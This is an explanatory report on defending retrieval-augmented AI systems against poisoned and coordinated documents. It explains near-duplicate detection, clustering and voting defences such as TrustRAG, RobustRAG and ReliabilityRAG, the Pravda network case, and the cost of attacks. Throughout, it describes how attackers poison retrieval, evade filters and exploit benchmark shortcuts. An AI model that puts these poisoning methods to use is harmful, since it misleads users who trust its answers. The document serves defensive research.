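One shared feature is weak evidence that two domains have the same owner. Suppose an operator compares 1,000 new domains, 40 of which belong to the dealer. The 1,000 domains form 499,500 pairs, and the dealer owns both domains in 780 of them. If a feature matches in 1% of unrelated pairs, it wrongly connects about 5,000 pairs. Requiring two such features to match cuts this to about 50, but only if the features are independent. They may not be. For example, two unrelated shops that hired the same web designer may share both a server and some standard text.

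### Near-duplicate text

Shingling with MinHash finds documents that share much of their wording. Andrei Broder published the method in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to remove near-copies of web pages. It works as follows:

1. Remove capitals and punctuation from each document, then list every run of w consecutive words. These runs are the document's shingles.
2. Define the similarity of documents A and B as J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together.
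3. Use a hash function to give every shingle a pseudo-random number, and keep only the smallest number for each document.
4. Repeat this with, for example, 128 different hash functions. Each document then has a signature of 128 numbers, however long it is.
5. Count the positions where two signatures agree. Their share of the total estimates J.

For example, "the new seal fits the P40 pump without any leaks" and "the new seal fits the P40 pump with no leaks" each have eight three-word shingles. They share five of 11 distinct shingles, so J is 5/11, or about 0.45. Small edits lower J less in a long text. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article affects three of its 498 shingles and leaves J at about 0.99.

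The estimate works because the hash function effectively shuffles the shingles, so every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. The documents have the same minimum only if both contain that shingle, which happens with probability J.

A million documents form 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. The operator can instead divide each signature into 16 bands of eight numbers and compare only documents that agree on a whole band. The probability that a pair is compared is then 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 95% when J is 0.8 and 3% when J is 0.45.

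Rewording defeats this method because it changes most of the shingles. Even a filter that compares meaning may miss reworded copies if it flags only very close matches. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried such a filter on PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions. It missed 68% of the texts when each began with the target question, which the attack's code adds, and 99% without the question.

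### Synchronised posting

Posting times can be compared even when posts have been reworded. CopyCatch, which Alex Beutel and colleagues published in 2013, uses the times of Facebook "likes" to find groups of accounts that sell them. It starts from a list of which account liked which page, and when. A group is suspicious if it contains at least n accounts and m pages, and each account liked at least a share ρ of those pages within Δt of a central time, which the algorithm sets separately for each page. The accounts can therefore like one page on Monday and another on Thursday and still match.

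The search for a group goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a few pages and a central time for each, for example from one account's likes.
2. Find the accounts that liked enough of these pages close to the central times.
3. Move each central time to the point where it captures the most likes from those accounts.
4. Replace pages that few of the accounts liked with pages that more of them liked together.
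5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the group stops growing, then flag it if it has at least n accounts and m pages.

A search engine could apply the same method to posts, with subjects in place of pages. If two unrelated accounts each post once about a product at random times in a 30-day month, the chance that they post within an hour of each other is about 1 in 360. The chance that this happens for five products is about 1 in 6 trillion. But real accounts don't post at random, because they respond to the same launches and news, so the search engine has to compare their timing with that of other accounts interested in the same subjects.

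The method also needs repeated behaviour. If forty accounts each recommend the dealer's seal once and post about nothing else, their posts coincide on only one subject, and a sudden interest in one subject can be genuine. Timing is harder to judge from outside the platform, since a search engine may have a record only of when its crawler found each post.

### Clustering the retrieved documents

A RAG system can look for coordination among the few documents it retrieves for a question. It can compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, to detect texts that make the same point in different words.

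*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defends against poisoned documents in two stages. It first uses K-means clustering to divide the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity. If the documents in one group are unusually similar, the system checks how much wording they share before removing the group, to avoid discarding good documents grouped with a single poisoned one. In the second stage, the language model writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining documents, and selects the more reliable information.

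The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with the model Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved texts.

| Poisoned texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| Both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single poisoned text, because there are no similar texts for it to form a tight group with. The second stage handles that case much better but relies on the model's own knowledge. The results for five poisoned texts also rely on that knowledge, since no legitimate text is left to supply the answer. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published clustering code on the top five results for 100 questions, and it removed every text for 84 of them. A model can often answer a general-knowledge question from memory, but probably not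 a question about which seal fits an obscure pump.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, avoid emptying the results by retrieving ten documents instead of five. Their system removes near-identical copies and groups the remaining documents by distance. It chooses the cut-off distance separately for each question by finding the largest gap in the sorted distances between documents and their nearest neighbours. Each group of three or more documents then receives a suspicion score

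S = r · log(n + 1) / σ

where r is the group's relevance to the question, n is the number of documents in it, and σ is their average distance from its centre. The system removes the group with the highest score. With five poisoned texts per question, this cut the attack success rate on Llama-2-13B from between 77 and 87% to between 2 and 8% across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

The attacker can try to make the poisoned texts less alike. When Jiao and colleagues split five texts into two distinct sets of three and two, the attack still succeeded on only 6% of HotpotQA questions. GuardRAG removed 99% of the poisoned texts, which suggests that the two sets usually ended up in the same group. A stronger attacker wrote 15 texts per question and used feedback from the defence to choose the five hardest to group. This raised the success rate to 23%, compared with 77% without the defence.

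GuardRAG's minimum group size prevents it from removing two poisoned texts on their own, but one or two can be enough to change an answer.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Filters that check documents individually work even when publication isn't coordinated. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two that look for text added to an irrelevant document to get it retrieved.

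RAGPart splits every document into five fragments and turns each into an embedding. It then averages the embeddings for every combination of, for example, three fragments, which gives ten combinations. It runs a separate search with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often. Text that affects only one or two fragments therefore has less influence. RAGMask hides one short stretch of a retrieved document at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply reduces the document's similarity to the question, RAGMask discards that stretch and ranks the document again.

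The researchers tested both methods on Natural Questions and FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents. In the attack shown below, a language model rewrote irrelevant documents to match the questions. The figures are averages over four retrievers, and RAGPart used three fragments per combination.

| Defence | Natural Questions: poisoned document retrieved | Natural Questions: relevant document retrieved, no attack | FiQA: poisoned document retrieved | FiQA: relevant document retrieved, no attack |
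|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 74% | 90% | 59% |
| RAGPart | 5% | 49% | 9% | 39% |
| RAGMask | 7% | 61% | 6% | 44% |

Both defences stop most of these attacks but make ordinary searches considerably worse. With RAGPart, a third of the Natural Questions searches that used to find a relevant document no longer do. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a false document that is genuinely about the question, such as one that places Mount Everest in Spain. The dealer's page about his seal is such a document.

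### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

A defence may test well because of how the experimenters wrote the poisoned texts. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used texts containing the question. Another five used texts that stood out for their length or repetition. Twelve evaluations did not report how many clean documents the defence rejected at the setting it would use in practice.

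The poisoned texts contain the exact question they target. On Natural Questions, a simple check for that question caught all of them and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean documents. RAGuard, a published filter that examines each document's wording and its similarity to the question, missed 19% of the poisoned texts. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the texts, RAGuard missed 76%. The system still retrieved 93% of the edited texts, so the deletion hardly weakened the attack.

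They also found that a filter can still rank documents fairly well after its fixed threshold has stopped working. Their own trained filter had caught every poisoned text in a medical collection, partly because those texts were short. They then padded the texts to a normal length with shuffled words. A poisoned text still scored as more suspicious than a clean one in 95% of comparisons, but the filter missed 99% of the poisoned texts because they now scored below the threshold, a failure that ranking results alone would not show. With a new threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents, the filter would have missed 32%.

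TrustRAG's clustering relies on the attack supplying five similar texts for each question, rather than on the question itself. On ten candidate documents per question, its published code removed 99.6% of PoisonedRAG's texts with the question and 98.0% without it. The same padding in the medical collection raised the share of poisoned texts it missed from zero to 83%. The share of clean documents it wrongly flagged ranged from 1% in the medical collection to 67% in a financial one.

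Kumar and Sahaym used only 40 test questions per collection, and they wrote most of the poisoned texts and rebuilt most of the filters themselves, so their rates may not apply to other systems. The deletion test is stronger evidence because it used the original attack's texts and made a single change. Operators should at least measure how many of their own clean documents a published filter rejects before they adopt it.

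### The Pravda network

The best-known case of coordinated publication aimed at AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and about 40 of its sites have domain names that refer to Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

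NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test a month later and found a much lower rate (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims from the network's sites |
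| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% of 416 |

The question sets explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had carried. Alyukov and colleagues included three claims that reliable outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers about these cited the network. The chatbots cited it in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers about obscure claims. Nearly all of these citations came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used the network to support a false claim.

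NewsGuard's counting rules may explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's publicity could also have improved later answers by giving chatbots new articles to find. In an informal test in November 2025, UTS (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories and linked to fact-checks.

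Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations came from data voids rather than successful manipulation, and their results do show that the network mattered mainly where reliable coverage was scarce. But both explanations can be true, since a publisher can flood the web in order to fill data voids. Neither test shows whether the articles also influenced the models' training.

Detection would have been easy here because the sites openly copy the same material. But counting all 150 sites as one source would not keep that material out of an answer if nobody else had written about the subject. The operator would also have to exclude that source or have the system report that it found no reliable answer.

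### Agreement without coordination

When a news agency reports that a pump seal is defective, two hundred newspapers may print the same text within an hour. MinHash would match the articles, and after several such stories CopyCatch could flag the newspapers as a group. If the operator then removed them all, the corpus would lose a correct safety warning.

In tests of GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages to clean search results. The system kept the highest-ranked copy of each, and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added reworded versions instead, the system treated them as suspicious groups and removed an average of 3.6 documents per question, and accuracy fell to 72%. Merging copies into one source is therefore much safer than deleting them, because it limits their combined influence but keeps the information.

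Websites that copy one another without coordinating cause the opposite error. Suppose a forum member gives the wrong diameter for a seal, a blogger repeats it, and eight shops copy the blogger over the next year. The sites pass the checks on timing and ownership because they have different owners and published months apart. A reader sees ten sources that agree, but all ten figures come from one person's incorrect measurement.

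To weigh this agreement, the operator needs to know whether the sources are independent, whatever their motives. Shared mistakes suggest that they are not. Ten shops may all give the correct diameter because each measured the seal, but if they all misspell the part number the same way, they probably copied it. The operator could then look for the earliest version and give the rest little extra weight.

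### Google's rules and their enforcement

Google's spam policies depend partly on why someone published a page, which software has to infer. The policies most relevant to coordinated publication are those against scaled content, misuse of expired domains and exploitation of a host site's reputation. The scaled-content policy applies whether people or software wrote the pages, and its examples include republishing scraped feeds after automatic translation or rewording. The site reputation policy exempts news publications that carry syndicated articles from other publications.

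These rules permit what the newspapers did in printing the agency story. They would probably apply to the dealer's forty sites if he filled them with near-identical pages.

Google's policies have explicitly prohibited manipulating AI answers since May 2026. Google began its second spam update of the year in June, and Search Engine Journal reports that the update enforces this rule along with the others. Google has not explained how it detects such attempts. It may rely on SpamBrain and manual reviews, as it does for most violations, or release a separate update for AI answers.

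It is also unclear how Google distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones. If a manufacturer sends a new pump to twenty reviewers, they may publish twenty similar but honest articles in the same week. Site owners have no tool that shows whether an AI answer used their page, according to Search Engine Journal, so an honest publisher that Google mistakes for part of a network may never find out.

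## Combining sources so that a minority cannot decide the answer

Detection will miss some of the parts dealer's documents, and a cap on new sources still lets a few into the results, where even one can change the answer. If the system limits how much each document can contribute, the dealer needs enough documents to outweigh the legitimate ones.

### One vote per document

Suppose a system retrieves ten documents for the question "Which seal fits the P40 pump?" A language model answers the question from each document separately, and the system picks the most common answer. If six genuine documents name the maker's seal and four false ones name the dealer's, the system picks the maker's seal. With five of each, there is a tie. A majority vote among ten documents therefore tolerates up to four false ones, provided every genuine document gives the right answer.

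Honest documents may also be wrong or say nothing useful. Let A be the number of honest documents that support the leading answer, and B the number that support its closest rival. If k′ false documents all back the rival, the leading answer still wins as long as

A − B > k′

For example, five of seven honest documents might name the maker's seal, while one names a different seal and one gives no answer. The lead is four, so three false documents cannot overturn it.

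### RobustRAG

Votes are easy to count in a multiple-choice test, but free text can express the same answer in many ways. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, dealt with this problem in a system they named RobustRAG. It isolates the documents, gets an answer from each, and then combines the answers. One version combines them by keyword:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, or replies "I don't know" if the document does not help.
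2. The system counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing to its count.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least μ answers, where μ = min(αn, β) and n is the number of documents that gave an answer.
4. The model writes the final answer from these keywords alone, without seeing the documents again.

For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten documents give an answer, μ is 2, so one false document cannot add a new keyword, but two can. The model would then receive the names of both seals and have to choose between them. If only five documents give an answer, μ is 1, so one false document can add a keyword. At these settings, the keyword version tolerates fewer false documents than a plain vote.

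A second version builds the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model reads each document separately and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across documents. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, k′ false documents can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most k′. In long answers, when the top two totals are close, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

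### What the certificate guarantees

A defence has certified robustness if there is a proof that no attack within stated limits can push the quality of an answer below a certain level. RobustRAG's proof assumes a limit only on the number of malicious passages among those retrieved. The attacker may write anything in them, place them at any rank and know fully how the defence works.

For each test question, the certification procedure works out every answer the system could give under such an attack. If all of them are correct, the question counts towards certified accuracy. The table gives results for the keyword version with the model Llama 2 7B and ten retrieved passages, at most one of them malicious. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events.

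| Share of questions answered correctly | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 61% | 57% |
| No defence, one poisoned passage | 9% | 33% |
| RobustRAG, no attack | 64% | 56% |
| RobustRAG, one poisoned passage | 64% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, certified against any one passage | 34% | 31% |

The attack barely affected RobustRAG's accuracy, but the proof covers only about half of the questions it answered correctly. Some of the others may be safe though the method cannot prove it, and a better attack might succeed on the rest. Certification covers a larger share of correct answers when answers are easy to count. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a plain majority vote had 78% accuracy without an attack and 69% certified accuracy. Each set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

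Xiang and colleagues calculated the certificate in tests, where they had the clean passages and the correct answer that the calculation needs. An operator does not have these for a new question, so live answers come without a certificate. Certified accuracy also falls as the number of malicious passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are malicious.

Long answers lose more quality. When the model wrote biographies without an attack, the keyword version lowered an automated quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, while the token version scored 70.6. In timing tests with another model, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system.

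### ReliabilityRAG: contradictions and rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with one answer per document, but uses the answers to decide which documents to keep. A second model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the system links the two documents in a graph. It then finds the largest set of documents with no links between them and generates the final answer from that set.

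If two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 5 name the maker's seal and documents 3, 4 and 6 name the dealer's, the system keeps 1, 2 and 5. If the dealer's page ranked first instead, the system would keep the documents that name his seal.

If the contradiction detector is perfect and honest documents never contradict one another, the method removes every malicious document as long as they make up less than half of the total. A second theorem allows the detector to make some mistakes, but it requires at least four fifths of the documents to be honest and applies only when there are many documents. For smaller numbers, Shen and colleagues ran simulations in which the detector wrongly found a contradiction in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of keeping a malicious document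 stayed near zero until about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were malicious.

Another test of the method used GPT-4o-mini and real search results, with one of the ten documents replaced by a false one. The table shows the share of RealtimeQA questions answered correctly.

| System | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
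| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG here, especially when the false document ranked last. It also produced better biographies, because the final model still received whole documents. On TriviaQA, another question set, both systems scored 60% when the false document ranked first.

However, putting whole documents back into the final prompt weakens the guarantee, because a document could lead the model to a harmless answer when read alone but a harmful one when read beside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover this case. RobustRAG's keyword version avoids the problem because its final prompt contains no documents.

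For larger result sets, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two documents each, giving more weight to high-ranked documents, and looks for contradictions between the samples' answers. If false documents have 10% of the total weight, each sample has a probability of 0.9², or 0.81, of containing none. Shen and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97.9% that at least half of the 20 samples will be free of false documents.

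That calculation looks optimistic compared with the researchers' own measurements. With 50 documents, the first-ranked one has about 10% of the weight. When a document containing a planted instruction ranked first, the final selection included it for 61% of questions, compared with 12% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. Many of the benign documents were irrelevant, so removing them gave the malicious one a larger share of what remained.

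The two groups disagree about whether a defence should trust rank. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making the top places hard to reach. Their argument is much weaker for a closed corpus, where a text that merely repeats the question can rank first. For such a corpus, Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals, such as an author's seniority or a document's last update, but a preference for recent updates would favour the attacker's new document.

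### RAGSentinel

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for disagreement among documents without generating an answer from each one. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then with each document added. RAGSentinel records how each document changes the encoder's internal state and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds a robust centre of what remains, removes documents far from that centre or from their nearest neighbours, and passes at most five of ten documents to the model.

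The proof that this removes every poisoned document depends on three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The honest documents produce similar changes in the encoder.
- The poisoned documents produce clearly different ones.

The last assumption restricts what the attacker can write, whereas RobustRAG's certificate allows any text.

The proof also requires the poisoned document to be very far from the honest ones. Suppose one document in ten is poisoned, and let D be the largest distance between any two honest documents. Subtracting the overall average makes the ten positions sum to zero. The theorem then requires the honest documents' average to lie more than 1.25D from the origin, so the poisoned document must lie nine times as far out in the opposite direction, more than 12.5D from the honest average. Few real searches are likely to meet that condition,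 so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B and ten retrieved documents. The attack added one PoisonedRAG text.

| System | Natural Questions: correct, no attack | Natural Questions: attack success | MS-MARCO: correct, no attack | MS-MARCO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 38% | 86% | 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 79% | 6% |
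| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 72% | 5% |

RAGSentinel reduced attacks slightly more than RobustRAG and ran about three times as fast. Its loss of accuracy varied between models. On MS-MARCO, it lost 14 points with Llama and none with Mistral 7B.

In a test with Mistral, the attack success rate stayed below 14% on all three question sets when two of the ten documents were poisoned. When four or more were poisoned, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. Attackers who knew the method but could not query the encoder did only slightly better than attackers who did not know the method. Quan and colleagues did not test attackers who could query the encoder.

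The method measures distance from the majority, although the paper describes the signal as a trace that a false claim leaves in the encoder. If nine documents repeat an old mistake and one corrects it, the correction is probably the outlier.

### A ceiling below the majority

All three methods work only if malicious documents are a minority, but none can ensure this. Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of malicious documents during retrieval, before RobustRAG combines the answers. A ceiling on new sources does this for attacks that use them.

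The earlier example capped new documents at three of the ten places, so they get three votes however many are added, and older sources get the other seven. In the table, all three new documents support the dealer's seal.

| What the seven older documents support | Votes for the maker's seal | Votes for the dealer's seal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven support the maker's seal | 7 | 3 | Maker's seal |
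| Six support the maker's, one the dealer's | 6 | 4 | Maker's seal |
| Five support the maker's, two the dealer's | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Four support the maker's, three give no answer | 4 | 3 | Maker's seal |
| Three support the maker's, four give no answer | 3 | 3 | Tie |

If every older document is honest and gives the right answer, any ceiling below half the places guarantees that answer. With ten places, the ceiling can be as high as four, but a ceiling of three leaves some room for honest mistakes.

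The operator can check the guarantee for each question, without knowing the right answer, by counting only the votes from older sources. If the leading answer is more than three votes ahead of every other, no number of new sources can change the result. If the lead is smaller, the answer depends partly on new sources, and the operator can ask for a review or warn the user. The check proves only that new sources cannot change the answer, which may still be wrong.

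The right ceiling depends on how the system combines documents. Three suits a plain vote and is just within the range where ReliabilityRAG worked in simulations. For RAGSentinel, one or two would be safer. RobustRAG's keyword version would need a higher threshold, requiring a word to appear in at least four answers.

An attacker can still get around the ceiling by waiting until his sources no longer count as new. Unless the operator dates each passage separately, the attacker can also avoid it by adding a false comment to an old page. If that page supported the right answer, the comment switches the page's vote to the attacker's answer, so the right answer's lead falls by two.

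### Too few useful documents

Only documents that answer the question can contribute votes against a false answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten documents may therefore provide only two or three useful votes.

A ceiling of three works only if at least four older documents give the right answer. If each of the seven older documents had an independent 31% chance of doing so, only about 14% of questions would meet this condition. Real questions vary more than this, since popular subjects have many good pages and obscure ones have few, but a ceiling of three is too high for many searches. The operator could lower it to one or retrieve more documents.

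Published tests can hide a shortage of honest votes. When Shen and colleagues varied the number of malicious documents, they first replaced the irrelevant ones with reworded copies of the useful ones, which gave ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG more honest votes than ordinary search results would. With four of ten documents malicious, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

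In a data void, the older documents may not contain an answer. New sources then have no lead to overcome, and even one false document wins the vote. To guarantee that new sources will not decide the answer, the system must decline to answer from them.

### Copies and honest disagreement

A vote is also less reliable when sites copy one another's mistakes, as in the earlier example of the wrong seal diameter. Suppose each of seven documents has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 0.3%. If all seven copied the same page, that chance is 10%, even though the vote is unanimous and passes the operator's check. Merging known copies into one vote would show how little evidence there is, but it may also leave too few votes for a guarantee.

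Honest documents also need to agree. If the question is which pump is best for a small cellar, four older reviews may recommend one model and three another. The lead is only one vote, so the dealer's three new reviews can decide the result. If two groups were the same size, ReliabilityRAG would favour the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could present both views or ask the user to clarify the question.

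Older documents may agree because they are out of date. If the maker replaced the P40's seal last week, seven old pages will outvote three correct new ones, and the operator's check will confirm that newly added pages cannot change the answer.

### Questions that need several documents

Some questions need facts from more than one document. A customer might ask whether the P40's seal is safe for drinking water. One page says that the pump takes seal S12, and another says that S12 is safe for drinking water. If the model reads each page separately, it answers "I don't know" both times, because neither page is enough by itself. If the dealer then publishes a page claiming that the P40's seal is unsafe, his claim gets the only vote and becomes the final answer.

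HotpotQA contains many questions of this kind. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on it with three models. Without an attack, the models answered 55 to 57% of questions correctly with the defence and 71 to 76% without it. One poisoned text still succeeded against RobustRAG on 23 to 34% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6 to 18% on Natural Questions. Against RAGSentinel, attacks succeeded on only 6 to 11% of HotpotQA questions, perhaps because it passes several documents to the model together.

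Stricter settings can stop more attacks but may leave few correct answers. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested their own simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA with a strict threshold. Only 1% of attacks succeeded, but the system answered 5% of questions correctly. They do not consider this result representative of RobustRAG, since other thresholds give a better balance.

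Xiang and colleagues propose splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. The system would first find which seal the P40 takes and then whether that seal is safe for drinking water. Each step needs its own honest majority. If the certificate held for 34% of questions at each step, as it did for RealtimeQA, and the steps were independent, both steps would be certified for about 12% of two-step questions.

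## What an attack costs

The parts dealer will pay for false sources only if he earns more from the changed answer than the sources cost. A rule about new sources can therefore stop him without catching every false one, as long as it makes the attack cost more than it earns him.

### Cost per surviving source

The operator will catch some of the dealer's sources before they affect an answer, and he has to pay for those too. On average, each source that survives costs him

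C = (e + h·t + c) / (1 − q)

- e is the entry price, which he pays to obtain one source, such as an account or a domain.
- h is the cost of keeping the source for a day.
- t is the number of days before the source can affect results.
- c is the cost of writing and posting its content.
- q is the probability that the operator detects the source before it has any effect.

If q is 0.5, he pays for two sources to end up with one. An attack that needs m surviving sources costs m·C, and it brings in

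V = N · a · b · g

Here N is the number of people who ask the question while the false documents are in place, a is the chance that each of them gets the false answer, b is the share of misled people who buy, and g is the profit on each sale. If 200 people ask which seal fits the pump, half get the false answer, a tenth of those buy the dealer's seal, and he makes $20 on each, the attack is worth $200 to him.

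### Market prices

Opening an account usually requires a code that the platform sends to a phone, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of the codes in 197 countries. The averages below are for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* covers the resale of ready-made accounts, and Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 firms that sell visibility in AI answers.

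| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code for one account, by country | UK $0.10, US $0.26, Australia $3.24, Japan $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| Code for one account, by platform (world average) | X and Instagram $0.10, TikTok and LinkedIn $0.11, Telegram $0.89, WhatsApp $1.02 | University of Cambridge |
| One fake comment (2022) | About 5 cents | University of Cambridge |
| One post on an established account, text included | $1.08 | Liu and colleagues |
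| Google Ads agency account from one reseller | £5 to €300 | DomainTools |
| AI-visibility service, English-language market | From $29 to $2,500 a month | Liu and colleagues |

The $1.08 is the $14 that the Fudan researchers paid, divided by the 13 posts they received.

Buying a verification code does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another, largely because platforms can recognise virtual phone numbers. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, a working account at the average American price per code would cost $1.24 at a 21% success rate and $0.29 at a 90% rate.

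The price is high in Japan because SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, but this gives little protection to a platform that also accepts British numbers. Someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an influence campaign on them needs local numbers. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

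Link prices vary from site to site, but the dealer can work out what a link is worth to him. A link from a strong page raised his score as much as 333 link-farm pages did. If he can put those pages on one host for a cent each, he should pay no more than $3.33 for the link. If the search engine counts domains instead of pages, and each domain costs him $10, the link is worth up to $3,330.

Language models have made content much cheaper. The 20 minutes that Germain spent on his hot dog article would cost $10 at $30 an hour. The Fudan vendor rewrote the client's material, supplied the accounts and published the posts for $1.08 each. Unless the vendor sold at a loss, the writing cost it less than that.

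Producing differently worded pages has also become cheaper. Forty of them once took about forty times as much writing as one, but a language model can now produce all forty for little more than the cost of one. Someone who knows enough about pumps still has to make the claim believable, but only once for the whole set.

### An entry fee, a delay and a ceiling

To compare the three rules, suppose the dealer needs five surviving sources. An account costs him $0.29 to buy and nothing to keep. A domain costs $10 for its first year and $0.03 a day to host. Content costs $1 per source, and the operator catches 10% of his sources even without a special rule. All these figures except the account price are assumptions.

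If bad sources have a half-life of H days during the 90-day delay, the share that survives is 0.9 × 2^(−90/H).

| Rule | Five accounts | Five domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7 | $61 |
| Entry fee of $10 per source | $63 | $117 |
| 90-day delay, no extra detection | $7 | $76 |
| 90-day delay, H = 180 days | $10 | $108 |
| 90-day delay, H = 30 days | $57 | $609 |
| Ceiling of three new sources in ten results | Impossible while the sources are new | Impossible while the sources are new |

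The entry fee makes the account attack nine times as expensive, but at $63 it still costs much less than the $200 the dealer expects to earn. The fee would have to be about $35 per source to remove his profit. The retired engineer would then have to pay that fee too, to publish one page that earns him nothing.

Waiting by itself costs the dealer almost nothing. Hosting a domain would take 333 days to cost as much as the $10 fee. The delay helps mainly by giving the operator time, because the cost of each survivor doubles every H days. If H is 30 days, the dealer has to start with about 44 accounts to end with five, and 44 accounts that promote one seal are easier to connect than five.

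A delay that starts when an account is opened hardly improves detection, because an account that has never posted gives the operator little evidence. If the delay starts when the document appears, people can examine the document during that time.

The operator may also detect the dealer's accounts all at once, through a feature they share. If the dealer enters five accounts at a time and either all or none survive, the expected cost is still $57, but he needs about nine attempts on average. Nine attempts at 90 days each take more than two years, unless he runs several groups at once and keeps them from looking related.

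A ceiling on new sources affects m rather than the price. If the system needs five votes to change its answer and admits at most three new sources, an attacker can't change the answer with new accounts, however many he creates. He can wait until his sources no longer count as new, but then he faces the same costs as under a delay. If one document can decide the answer, the ceiling doesn't stop him, and he needs only a single account, which costs $1.43.

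At account prices, the three dull pages that would crowd out the engineer's warning under the ceiling cost the dealer $4.30.

### Paying with computation

The idea of charging for entry has a long history in email. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender should pay in computing time, an approach now called proof of work. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. The puzzle must have three properties:

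- Solving it takes moderate effort, for example ten seconds.
- Checking the solution is easy, for example a hundredth of a second.
- Solving many puzzles together saves almost nothing, so a bulk sender gets no discount.

Dwork and Naor also allowed for honest people who send a lot of mail. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and sell its use for approved bulk mailings. Recipients could exempt friends and mailing lists.

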